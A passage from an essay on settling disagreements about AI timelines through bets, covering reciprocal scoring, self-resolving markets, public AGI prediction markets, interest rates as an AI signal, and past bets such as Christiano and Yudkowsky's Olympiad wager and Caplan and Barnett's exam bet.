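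A second study had no such anchor. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters estimated US COVID deaths and the effects of 13 policies, with bonuses for matching the other team. The teams ranked the policies very similarly by lives saved in 2020, with a correlation of 0.83. In a survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. Their most common reason was that their own team's median seemed a good predictor of the other team's median, even if it was inaccurate.

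### Markets that settle on their last forecast

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that uses a later, better-informed participant in place of the outcome. People arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and report a probability. After each report, the market has a small chance of ending. The last person's probability, r, then determines what most of the others earn. Someone who moved the forecast from q₀ to q receives

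r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)).

The payout is proportional to the improvement in the expected logarithmic score, calculated as if the last forecast, r, were the true probability. Suppose Ana moves the forecast from 30% to 50%, at $1,000 per unit of score. She earns $172 if the last forecast is 60% and loses $167 if it is 20%.

Ana might mislead the person who determines her payment. In one of the paper's examples, payments depend on the score itself instead of the improvement, and the forecast starts at 50%. The first person receives a clue that lowers their probability to 49%, while a different clue would have raised it to 99%. The second person knows almost nothing, so they believe and repeat whatever the first person reports. An honest report of 49% therefore scores −0.693, while a false report of 99% scores higher, at −0.055.

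The remedy is to put many people between Ana and the last forecaster. Each brings new evidence, so the effect of her lie fades. The last few participants have too few people after them, so they receive a flat fee instead. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that if k people with new evidence follow her, the last forecast she should expect differs from her own belief by at most

¼ × ((1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)) × (1 − δ)^k.

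Here η is the smallest probability of any clue, whichever answer is correct, and 1 − δ measures how similar the clues are when the answer is "yes" and when it is "no", with 1 meaning that they reveal nothing. If everyone gets a yes-or-no clue that is right 70% of the time, η is 0.3 and 1 − δ is 0.917, and 45 later participants are enough to bring the difference below one percentage point. If the clues are right only 60% of the time, the formula gives 149.

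With enough later participants, honest forecasting is an equilibrium. If everyone instead repeats the same number, nobody improves the forecast, so nobody earns a score-based payment. This makes such laziness less attractive than it would be under a simple prize for agreement.

The proof assumes that people are rational, care only about their expected winnings and start from the same prior beliefs. It also assumes that, once the true answer is known, one person's clue doesn't help predict another's. AI forecasters mostly read the same papers and try the same models, so a panel of 150 people may have far fewer than 150 independent clues.

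The assumption of a common prior is an even bigger problem for Ana and Ben. The paper builds on Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people with the same prior cannot knowingly disagree. Ana and Ben know each other's probabilities and still differ by 40 points, so at least one of the theorem's conditions must fail for them, and the proof doesn't cover their case.

Srinivasan and colleagues did not test their market, but others have tested simpler ones that pay the closing price. In *Self-resolving Information Markets*, Ahlstrom-Vij argues that traders will take the question at face value and bet as they would in an ordinary market. In his play-money experiment, people saw balls drawn from an urn and traded on the share that were black. The markets that paid the closing price were as accurate as ordinary ones.

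*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such schemes, warns that few participants passed a comprehension check, so they may not have noticed the difference between the markets. It calls a market that pays its own closing price "a bubble without a fundamental value". It also describes an experiment by Slamka and colleagues with 78 people, in which all three self-resolving designs did slightly worse than an ordinary market and none beat chance on yes-or-no questions.

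### When everyone makes the same mistake

All these schemes reward people for predicting opinion. In the reciprocal scoring model, if everyone's estimate is too low by the same amount, each person still does best by submitting their own estimate, and the payments are the same as if the estimates were right.

The two COVID teams show how this can happen. Their combined median forecast for US deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000, but almost 317,000 had died by the end of September. Other projections for 2020 were similar, so the scoring method probably didn't cause the error. But anyone who predicted the true figures would have earned less than someone who shared their mistake.

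Forecasters have made shared mistakes about AI too. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Under a quadratic score based on the outcome, a forecast of 50% would have received a penalty of 0.25, and a forecast of 2.3% a penalty of 0.95. If the score had measured distance from the superforecasters' 2.3% instead, the penalties would have been 0.23 and zero.

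Defenders of reciprocal scoring reply that forecasters with strong records have a good chance of being right, so it makes sense to reward people for predicting their forecasts. This is reasonable for questions like the ones on which they earned their records. But in the same tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on risks to humanity by 2100. A good record therefore gives little guidance in choosing a panel to forecast the distant future.

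Defenders can also point out that the alternative is often no incentive at all. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that even modest gains in information, limited to planning one to five years ahead, could save an enormous number of lives. In one experiment described in the review of these schemes, people could do extra unpaid work to gather evidence before guessing which of two boxes was correct. People whose pay depended on others' answers did more of this work than people on a flat fee, but less than people paid for being right. In another experiment, however, a flat fee produced more honest answers, because people paid to agree learned over many rounds to coordinate on false ones.

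The objection is weaker when the forecasts that determine payment come years later. If everyone underestimates AI today but the evidence changes their minds by 2030, people who predicted the change will profit. Reciprocal scoring lacks this advantage if both groups forecast at the same time, and so does a self-resolving market that ends within a week. A rolling contract can penalise a shared error, but only once the bettors have recognised it.

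Organisers can also tie a distant question to a nearer one. The review describes a method for this called choice-matching. In its example, forecasters predict how much of the world's energy will come from fusion in 2100 and whether a company will reach a fusion milestone by 2030. They earn money for their own accuracy on the 2030 question and for the accuracy on it of others who gave the same answer about 2100. Payments then depend partly on real events, but honesty about 2100 pays only if forecasters expect those who share their view of 2100 to do best on the 2030 question.

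### Which disagreements later forecasts can settle

Paying out on later forecasts works best when evidence will arrive gradually and both sides will respond to it. Patel, for example, shortened his timeline for superintelligence considerably during 2026. If he had made a rolling contract with someone who had a shorter timeline, that person could have collected some winnings at the next settlement, before superintelligence arrived and while the money was still useful. An ordinary bet on the same milestone would not have paid them until superintelligence arrived.

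Rolling contracts also suit milestones without a precise test, because Ana and Ben can report a probability without agreeing on exactly what would count as reaching them. But if they understand the milestone differently, their reports may never converge, and the average will combine the probabilities of two different events.

These schemes are much less useful if AI advances suddenly. The blog post *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* considers applying the design by Srinivasan and colleagues to AI risk. Its writer expects traders to gather a lot of weak evidence before AI becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity, including evidence about how quickly AI is improving. But such a market would be biased against scenarios in which AI destroys humanity before anyone learns anything new. The writer still prefers having good incentives in some scenarios to having them in none, though the design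 also increases the risk of manipulation.

A panel can't help people who disagree about whom to trust. If Ana thinks superforecasters are always slow to recognise AI progress, a bet on their median in 2030 depends on how quickly they catch up as well as how quickly AI advances. She could be right about 2060 and lose because the panel is still sceptical in 2030. Putting AI forecasters on the panel that settles their own bets would create a different problem. *Evidence Markets* (2026), which describes a market where traders submit evidence as well as forecasts, notes that the usual guarantees of honesty do not straightforwardly apply when the same people trade and check each other's evidence.

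Kokotajlo and Erdil have little need to pay out on later forecasts, since their disagreement concerns the next few years and they can wait for the result. For longer disagreements, a commenter on Besiroglu's post suggested betting on how a market price or a Metaculus forecast will change over a few years. With enough participants, that price or forecast would be much harder for Ana or Ben to influence than the average of their own reports.

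## Using public markets on AI progress

Ana and Ben could also trade at a public price instead of negotiating. On Kalshi and Polymarket, people trade contracts like theirs for real money. Manifold runs similar markets with play money, and Metaculus collects probability forecasts without trading. All four have questions about AI, but few of these are about what Ana and Ben disagree on.

### What people trade

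Much of the trading is on which company is ahead in a given month. In mid-October 2026, Polymarket's prices gave Google a 70% chance of having the best AI model at the end of the month, Anthropic 23% and OpenAI less than 1%, according to *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026). Meta's chance had risen from about 1.5% to 3.5% after it launched its Muse Wonder models.

The outcome of a market on the best AI depends on which ranking the contract names. Robinhood's *Best AI at the end of 2025* describes an earlier contract that used LM Arena, a site where people vote between chatbots' answers. If two models tied for first place, every company's contract would pay nothing. A Kalshi contract for 31 December 2026 uses the coding average on LiveBench, a set of tests whose questions change regularly. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) reported that Anthropic led that table in August, while Google's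 Gemini 3.7 Flash was 16th.

Traders priced Anthropic at nearly 60 cents in the coding contract, but a panel of eight gave it a median chance of 35%, slightly below OpenAI's 36.7%. Someone who trusted the panel would have expected log-growth of about 0.127 from a Kelly bet against Anthropic, more than Ben expected from his bet with Ana, and the bet would have settled in four months. The panel also gave a 9.5% chance to companies that Kalshi had not listed. If one of those companies won, all nine contracts would expire worthless, so by the panel's estimates their fair prices added up to about 90 cents instead of a dollar.

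Rankings are weak evidence about timelines, though, because every company's models could improve enormously, or hardly at all, without changing the order. Contracts on AGI address the disagreement more directly, but they usually attract less money.

The table below compares the two kinds of contract, along with one on Anthropic's stock market value. The Kalshi figures are from Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet that lets people trade Kalshi's contracts. The June figures for Polymarket are from Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027* and ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*; both sites track Polymarket trades. The November figures are from Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*.

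| Contract | Platform | Date | Price | Total traded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top AI model in January 2026 | Kalshi | January 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro, 97% | $1.12 million |
| Best AI on 24 January 2026 | Kalshi | January 2026 | Gemini, 99% | $882,000 |
| When OpenAI will announce AGI | Kalshi | January 2026 | Before 2030, 40% | $507,000 |
| Anthropic has the best model at the end of June | Polymarket | June 2026 | 85% | $1.82 million |
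| OpenAI announces AGI by the end of 2026 | Polymarket | June 2026 | 12% | $78,000 |
| Anthropic's value when it goes public | Polymarket | November 2026 | $1.50–1.75 trillion, 65.5% | $319,000 |

By June, 504 traders had traded an average of about $155 each on Polymarket's AGI contract. In the growth bet, Andrew Ho alone staked $200,000, more than two and a half times the total traded on the Polymarket contract. Only $9,139 was available to trade against on Polymarket at the time, so Ben's Kelly stake of $6,667 would have used up most of it and moved the price a long way.

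The contract's trading volume was ordinary for these platforms. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* gives a median volume of $82,000 for 2,821 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket that track risks such as wars and bank failures. The 2025 edition of Polymarket's AGI contract drew $358,000 from about 1,000 traders, according to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025*. Kalshi's AGI contract had also traded about as much as its contract on the best AI at the end of 2026. But the AGI contract covers several years, while the contract on a single day in January drew $882,000.

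Trading volume can overstate how much people have at stake, because it counts every trade, including money that passes back and forth between the same traders. Open interest, the value of the contracts still outstanding, is a better measure. High volume also doesn't necessarily mean that traders disagree, since they were nearly unanimous when Gemini stood at 99%.

Trading also costs money when buyers and sellers quote different prices. In early November, a "yes" contract on Anthropic being worth $1.50–1.75 trillion cost 68.3 cents and a "no" contract cost 37.3 cents. Buying both would have cost 105.6 cents and paid out exactly one dollar. Anyone who put the probability between 62.7% and 68.3% could not expect to profit from buying either contract.

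### Contracts on an announcement

The real-money contracts on AGI pay when a company says it has AGI. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* gives the full terms of one Kalshi contract, which requires a company to officially announce that it has "achieved, attained, reached, or developed" AGI. Calling a system "AGI-like", "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" doesn't count. The company can be private, as long as at least two of the listed news organisations cover its finances or profile. The terms don't define AGI or require a test.

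In June 2026, the prices implied a 64% chance of such an announcement before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031. That spring, the typical LEAP expert gave about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, under a demanding definition. These figures are compatible because a company can announce AGI long before LEAP's experts would agree that it exists.

The formula for proxies illustrates how little we can learn from such a contract. Suppose Ben gives real AGI a 10% chance before 2030 and thinks some company would certainly announce it. He could still consider 71 cents a fair price if he thought there was a 68% chance that a company would announce AGI even if nobody had built it. If Ana agrees with him about companies' behaviour but gives real AGI a 50% chance, her probability of an announcement is 84%. Their 40-point gap has shrunk to 13 points, and they are mostly betting on how companies will use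 the term "AGI".

Kokotajlo and Erdil might even take the same side of the 2029 contract. Kokotajlo put the probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, and Erdil put it around 20%. If both expected companies to announce AGI only after such an event, Erdil would sell the contract at 64 cents, and Kokotajlo would too unless his probability was above 64%. If both expected a premature announcement, they might both buy.

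The prices also imply that, if no company has announced AGI before 2029, there is a 19% chance of an announcement during 2029 but only a 7% chance during 2030. A forecaster would need an unusual reason to expect such a drop. The interest traders forgo on money tied up in long contracts may partly explain it, since it discourages them from correcting small errors in distant prices.

Kalshi's older contract covers only OpenAI and has a much shorter rule. It pays if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI, and OpenAI is the source for settling it. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* shows spring 2026 prices of 15% for before 2027, 26% for before 2028 and 44% for before 2030. The Information had earlier reported that traders on both Kalshi and Polymarket put the chance of OpenAI announcing AGI during the following year at 11% to 15%. Manifold traders, who were betting on when AGI would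 arrive rather than on an announcement, thought it equally likely to come before or after 2036.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI came close to testing these rules. At a press briefing for its new model, GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and he closed the briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". When a journalist asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

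Kalshi's contract covering any company should not pay out on these words, because Brockman didn't say that OpenAI had achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI, and he avoided saying so when asked directly. The contract covering only OpenAI has no list of excluded phrases, but it still requires an announcement that OpenAI has attained AGI, so it should not pay out either.

Polymarket's terms leave more room for argument. The contract pays if OpenAI or an official representative announces that it has created AGI by the end of 2026. Its main source is official information from OpenAI, but it also allows "a consensus of credible reporting". International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reported that Brockman, who is clearly an official representative, said "I think it might be about this model" when asked whether AGI might have arrived. A trader holding "yes" could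 collect such reports and argue that the press understood him to be announcing AGI. Someone who had bought at 12 cents in June would receive more than eight times their money if that argument succeeded.

The argument for "no" is stronger because the reports describe a new era, which is vaguer than claiming to have created a particular thing, and they include Brockman's refusal to make a formal declaration. Siegler summed up the answer as "yes-ish" and thought OpenAI was using AGI as a marketing term.

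An announcement of AGI can also depend on business considerations. OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft attached consequences to AGI, so both companies had a reason to care when OpenAI declared it. Once the agreement changed, OpenAI could use the word more freely. A change in a business agreement could therefore raise the price of a prediction market contract on AGI even if AI had not become more capable.

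### Who decides a dispute

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US government agency, regulates the exchange Kalshi, which decides whether the event in a contract has happened. Traders can complain about a decision but don't vote on it. This makes decisions fairly consistent, but traders have to trust a company that wants to keep its customers and its regulator satisfied.

Polymarket's international market settles bets through a system called UMA. An approved person proposes an answer and puts up a deposit. If nobody challenges the proposal within a short period, it stands. If someone does and the dispute continues, holders of UMA's cryptocurrency vote, and those who have committed more of it get more votes. Voters on the losing side forfeit a small part of their holdings.

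UMA's voters therefore have a reason to predict how other voters will interpret the contract, much like the forecasters in the last section who earned money by matching a panel. This works if everyone expects the others to read the rules carefully. But large token holders have more influence, and they may also have bet on the answer. ClearMarket classifies the AGI contract as having several sources and no tie-break between them, so voters have no rule to follow if OpenAI and the press disagree.

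The outcome of a bet can depend on the meaning of an everyday word, as a 2025 dispute over "suit" showed, and "AGI" has a much less settled meaning. Polymarket's traders had bet more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. He appeared at a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, which many news organisations called a suit, but UMA's voters decided that the answer was "no".

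On Manifold, the person who wrote a question usually decides the answer, and on Metaculus the site's staff do. Mistakes there matter less because nobody loses cash. Ana and Ben could base a private bet on one of these questions, as Grilo did with a Metaculus question in his offer to people with short timelines, but whoever decides the answer might not know that money depends on it.

### Tests instead of announcements

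Metaculus's best-known AGI questions are about what an AI system can do. The more demanding one requires a single system to pass four tests. It must convince judges that it is human during a two-hour conversation that can include text, images and audio. It must assemble a complicated model car from the instructions. It must score at least 75% on every subject of the MMLU exam and average 90%. It must also solve 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS coding test on its first attempt.

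Meeting these conditions doesn't depend on whether a company calls its system AGI. But the model car requirement makes the question partly about robots, so an AI that does every office job as well as a professional could fail this test for years. A forecaster who expects automated office work in 2028 and capable household robots in 2035 should give a much later date on Metaculus than in a discussion of AI's effect on white-collar jobs.

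The easier question, on "weakly general" AI, is outdated in a different way. It requires a system good enough to win the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a contest for conversational programs last held in 2019. The same system must also do well on a test of interpreting ambiguous pronouns, outscore three-quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, and explore all 24 rooms of the first level of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

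Modern AI systems are far beyond school mathematics, but developers have little commercial reason to prove that one system can do all four tasks under the stated conditions. The wording can therefore delay the official date of "weakly general" AI until somebody runs the tests. Barnett faced the same problem with his dishwashing robot.

For Ana and Ben, a Metaculus question is more useful as a source of wording than as a place to bet. They could copy the conditions they both consider relevant, drop the model-car test if they care about office work, and agree to pay someone to run the remaining tests each year. That would cost more than waiting for a press release, but the result would depend on AI's abilities.

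### Trading on inside information

People inside AI companies often know things that determine the result of a public contract, such as a model's release date or test score. The Information reported that companies were scrambling to stop employees from betting with confidential information. Employees could win a lot of money, since bets on one new OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million in a week.

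Kalshi's AGI contract bars from trading anyone who has important non-public information about the subject, as well as employees of the organisations it uses as sources. Its list of sources includes news outlets and simply "company", so the rule could be read as barring everyone who works for a company that might announce AGI.

Insiders can make a price more accurate. If an engineer knows that a release will slip to next month and sells "yes" contracts on a release this month, the price falls before the public learns of the delay. This helps anyone who only wants a forecast of the release date. But the engineer profited by knowing the schedule, so the profit is weak evidence that the engineer understands AI progress better than the people who lost.

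Inside trading also discourages people who have done careful research. Suppose Ana wants to buy "yes", and a share s of the sellers she might meet know the answer. Those sellers will trade with her only if the answer is "no". If her own probability is p, she should lower it once she finds a willing seller, to

p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p).

If p is 50% and a fifth of the sellers know the answer, Ana's probability falls to 44%, so she should still buy at 30 cents. If her research had led her only to 35%, the same calculation would give her 30%, and she would have no reason to trade. Inside information therefore drives out people with a small advantage first, though many useful corrections to a price come from them.

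Contracts on announcements are also weak because some insiders can choose the outcome. Brockman, OpenAI's president, could probably have made the company's AGI contracts pay out by answering "yes" to one question. With a trading volume of $78,000, he had no serious financial reason to do so. If these markets grew large enough to attract experts' savings, someone who drafts the company's announcements would be more tempted to influence the outcome for profit.

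Insider-trading rules keep some of the people whose views matter most out of public markets on AI progress. Many AI researchers work at AI companies or hear confidential news from people who do. A researcher who knows a company's plans for next year may have to stay out of a market even if those plans didn't influence their view of 2040, and the price then leaves out their opinion. Two experts could instead bet privately on a distant milestone, and each could disclose any relevant information before they agreed on the odds.

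### Interest rates as a bet on AI

The much larger bond market may already contain a forecast of transformative AI, although none of its contracts mention AI. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that long-term interest rates would be high if investors expected such AI soon. "EMH" stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect available information.

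One argument concerns real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. If people expect AI to make them much richer in ten years, they have less reason to save, because an extra dollar will be worth less to them then. They may even want to borrow against that wealth and spend more now. If they expect AI to kill everyone, they also have less reason to save. In either case, borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract savings.

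In a simple version of the theory,

r = ρ + R·g + x,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, R is relative risk aversion, g is the yearly growth of consumption and x is the yearly probability of extinction. With ρ at 1%, R at 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 3%. If people expected growth of 15%, it would be 16%. If they expected ordinary growth and a 10% yearly risk of extinction, it would be 13%.

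When Chow and colleagues wrote, real rates on long-term government bonds were far below these levels, at around 1.5% for 30-year US bonds. They concluded that either transformative AI was further away than many people in the field thought, or the bond market was badly wrong. They supported the theory with data from many countries showing that long-term real rates tended to be higher when people expected faster growth. They also cited research suggesting that people save less when they expect to die sooner or fear a nuclear war.

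Unlike an AGI contract, a bet on interest rates needs no definition of AGI and no judge, and it covers both a boom and a disaster caused by AI. The market is also huge, since the US government alone owes tens of trillions of dollars. Someone with short timelines can borrow for a long period at a fixed rate, or sell bonds short, which means borrowing bonds, selling them and buying them back later. If other investors come to expect transformative AI, rates will rise, bond prices will fall and the short seller will profit before it arrives.

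The theory rules out near-certainty about short timelines more easily than it rules out moderate probabilities. Suppose that transformative AI would make people four times as rich by the time a bond matured. With a risk aversion of 1, the bond's final payment would be worth a quarter as much to them. If they give this outcome a probability p, they should pay 1 − 0.75p times the normal price for the bond. Spreading the discount over the life of the bond gives the increase in its yearly interest rate:

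| Probability of transformative AI before the bond matures | Increase on a 10-year bond | Increase on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 percentage points | 0.3 points |
| 30% | 2.5 points | 0.8 points |
| 50% | 4.7 points | 1.6 points |
| 90% | 11.2 points | 3.7 points |

A 30-year rate of 1.5% is hard to reconcile with investors giving a 90% chance of transformative AI within 30 years, because the normal rate would then have to be below −2%. A 30% chance is more plausible, as it would require a normal rate of 0.7%. Nobody observes the normal rate directly, so AI expectations could be adding 0.8 points without anyone recognising the cause. The 10-year rate is more sensitive, but only to forecasts for the next ten years.

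Later evidence has not favoured the view that investors were becoming convinced of transformative AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, 2025) examined US bonds around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term interest rates typically fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. In the paper's model, this means investors lowered their growth forecasts or thought extreme outcomes, including extinction and an end to scarcity, had become less likely.

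Their result measures changes in opinion, not its level. An impressive release could still have disappointed investors who had expected an even better model. There were few major releases, and bond prices react to many other kinds of news. The study also ends well before the acceleration that caused Lifland and colleagues to shorten their timelines in November 2026.

Investors might also respond to AI in ways that the simple theory leaves out. Workers who fear losing income to AI would save more, which would push interest rates down. If bond buyers thought there was a 30% chance of transformative AI, and that a dollar would then be worth one and a half times as much to them, the rate on a 10-year bond would fall by 1.4 percentage points. Uncertainty about growth can have a similar effect, since cautious people save more when they can't predict their future income.

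Defenders of the bond argument can reply that owners of shares and other capital hold most financial wealth and would gain from an AI boom. Their reduced need for savings might affect interest rates more than workers' fear does. This is plausible, but it would mean that interest rates depend on who owns what after AI arrives, as well as on when it arrives.

A believer in short timelines also needs other investors to change their minds in time. In the table's example, if investors raised their 10-year probability from 10% to 50%, a 10-year bond would lose about 32% of its value, and Ana could make money if she had sold it short. If they stayed at 10% until the milestone arrived, she would pay the trade's costs for years and might collect only when money mattered less to her. She would also lose if a recession pushed interest rates down in the meantime, even if she was right about AI.

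A small group of believers also can't do much to correct the price. People with more money have more influence on bond prices, as they do on prediction market prices, and the largest bondholders include central banks and pension funds that buy for reasons unrelated to AI. A rise in rates could equally come from government borrowing or from companies competing for money to build data centres. Ana and Ben could bet on the 10-year real rate at the end of 2028 and settle the bet without arguing over wording, but they would first have to agree on how much of any change to attribute to AI.

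## Judging whether the disagreement has been resolved

When a bet settles, an observer knows who won but still has to decide how much to infer about the two forecasters. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, the probability the winner gave to what happened divided by the probability the loser gave it. If AI reaches Ana and Ben's milestone, the ratio is 50 to 10, or 5:1 in Ana's favour. If it doesn't, the ratio is 90 to 50, or 1.8:1 in Ben's favour. An observer who began undecided would be 83% confident in Ana after a "yes" and 64% confident in Ben after a "no".

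The outcome would be weaker evidence in Kokotajlo and Erdil's disagreement. If we take Kokotajlo's probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029 as 50% and Erdil's as 20%, an explosion by then would favour Kokotajlo by 2.5:1, and its absence would favour Erdil by 1.6:1.

### How many milestones it takes

Suppose the observer wants evidence of 20:1, which is enough to go from undecided to 95% confident. Likelihood ratios from independent bets multiply, so their logarithms add up, and the target is ln 20, or 3.00. If Ana's 50% is correct, each milestone adds on average

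0.5 ln 5 − 0.5 ln 1.8 = 0.511

in her favour. If Ben's 10% is correct, each adds

0.9 ln 1.8 − 0.1 ln 5 = 0.368

in his. Dividing 3.00 by these averages gives about six milestones if Ana is right and about eight if Ben is. At one milestone every four years, that means 24 or 32 years.

Luck can change these numbers a lot. Two "yes" results in a row give 25:1 for Ana, while Ben needs six "no" results in a row to pass 20:1. If Ana is right, the evidence after six milestones has a 66% chance of favouring her by at least 20:1 and an 11% chance of favouring Ben. If Ben is right, the evidence after eight milestones has only a 43% chance of favouring him by at least 20:1.

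The amount of evidence needed also depends on the observer's starting opinion. Someone who initially gave Ana only a 10% chance of being the better forecaster would need evidence of 180:1 to become 95% confident in her, which takes about ten milestones.

### Milestones that arrive together

These counts assume that the milestones are independent, but the same chips, money and research methods drive AI progress on many tasks at once.

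Suppose Ana and Ben agree that AI progress this decade will be either fast or slow. If it is fast, AI has an 80% chance of reaching each milestone on their list, and if it is slow, a 5% chance. Ana thinks fast progress is 60% likely and Ben thinks it is about 7% likely, so Ana still gives any single milestone a 50% chance and Ben gives it 10%. Two "yes" results now favor Ana by 8.6:1, instead of the 25:1 they would if the milestones were independent, and six "no" results favor Ben by 2.3:1 instead of 34:1.

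Adding more milestones after that barely helps. A long list can show at most whether progress was fast, and Ana gave fast progress nine times the probability that Ben did. Even if they bet on a hundred tasks, the evidence can never favour Ana by more than 9:1 or Ben by more than 2.3:1. A basket of tasks with a single deadline, like the seven that Barnett and Besiroglu chose, is therefore closer to one bet than to seven. Stronger evidence has to come from later years, when the pace of progress could be different.

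### The Olympiad bet

In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about how AI would develop and found one forecast on which they clearly differed. Christiano set out the terms in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at one of the International Mathematical Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, provided the AI was built before that contest. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, and Christiano eventually treated this as exactly 16%.

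Yudkowsky and Christiano staked "epistemic credit" instead of money. Yudkowsky would get one bit if AI won gold, because he had given that outcome twice the probability Christiano had. Christiano would get an eighth of a bit if it didn't, because his probability for that outcome was 92%, only 1.1 times Yudkowsky's 84%. In a Kelly bet where each had a $1,000 bankroll, Christiano would have risked $333 and Yudkowsky $45.

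In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Math Olympiad problems. According to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, the model worked under the same rules as human contestants, in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. The terms still left room for argument, because Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano, in a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, preferred the stricter condition that the AI be built before the contest. The difference didn't affect the outcome, because Christiano confirmed the result and the Manifold market paid out on "yes".

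Christiano had also written down in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt jump in AI's abilities, from 30% to perhaps 50%. By his figures, the 25% should have fallen only to about 24% without a gold medal. He expected to raise his probabilities somewhat less if AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems. That is roughly what happened, since the gold came only in the fourth year and OpenAI's model failed to solve the sixth and hardest problem.

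His timeline has since shortened far more than that. In 2026 he told Patel there was a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. AI also progressed in other ways during the four years between the two forecasts, so the Olympiad can explain only a small part of the change. Christiano's post gives no matching figures for Yudkowsky, who had less reason to change his mind because he won.

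The result was weak evidence about the two men's broader theories. One reader thought a win for Yudkowsky should raise his credibility by a factor of 1.05, not 2. Christiano largely agreed that observers shouldn't take the factor of two literally. Another commenter pointed out that the bet compared a few hours of Christiano's thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, while the real question was whose model of AI was right. Christiano had never worked in automated theorem proving, and he said the result would be little evidence about whether progress is smooth in fields where many companies compete. After the market paid out, a reader said they had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

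Some of the evidence had also arrived before the bet settled. AI had reached silver-medal standard in July 2024, and shortly before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* warned that some results could create hype without revealing anything new. Anyone following the field should have changed their mind gradually and had less to learn from the announcement.

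### The exam bet

Caplan made his bet with Matthew Barnett after ChatGPT got a D on Caplan's autumn 2022 labour economics midterm. He thought that at least 95% of new technologies deliver far less than promised, and expected the same of AI. Barnett disagreed, and Caplan published their terms in *AI Bet!* in January 2023. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett selects. If it gets an A on at least five, Barnett wins. Each staked $500, and Barnett paid his in advance. Barnett can appeal against unfair grading to another economist, Alex Tabarrok.

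Three months after the D, GPT-4 took the same exam and scored 73 out of 100, an A and the equivalent of fourth place in the class. Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that he would have expected a C in 2023, a B in three years and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If the grades on the six exams were independent, that even mix would have given Barnett only an 11% chance of winning. If the same AI would get either all As or all Bs, his chance would have been 50%, which is what the even odds implied. So Caplan's forecast for a single exam isn't enough to determine how good the bet should have looked to him.

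Caplan first suspected that GPT-4 had seen his published answers, but friends assured him that its training data was too old. That explanation became less plausible in autumn 2023, when GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90 on a new midterm, on which 50 was enough for an A (Caplan, in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*).

The bet remains open until 2029. Caplan declined to concede after the first A because he thought he still had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck, and because inflation was reducing the value of what he might owe. Manifold traders later put his chance at 7%.

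Caplan changed his mind about GPT-4, writing that "base rates have clearly failed me" and calling it a true exception to the rule about overhyped technology. His wider timeline seems to have moved much less. He agreed to another bet with Barnett, in which he will pay $2,000 worth of shares, at their current value, if world output grows by more than 30% above its previous yearly peak by 2043 (Bet On It). When he bet against Holden Karnofsky, he still expected AI to resemble electricity or the internet and take decades to have its full effect.

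A reader of the original terms had argued that exam results are weak evidence of the skills AI needs at work. Someone who accepts this can admit being wrong about the exams and still expect slow economic change without contradiction.

Barnett's timeline had shortened before he made the exam bet. By November 2022 he expected to lose the bet on a basket of AI tasks that he and Besiroglu had offered that April. In a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, one of the two wrote that "my AI timelines were simply too long" and that he hadn't thought carefully enough about the tasks. The AI progress that made them likely to lose was also good evidence about timelines, and they could revise their views before the deadline.

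### The forecasting tournament

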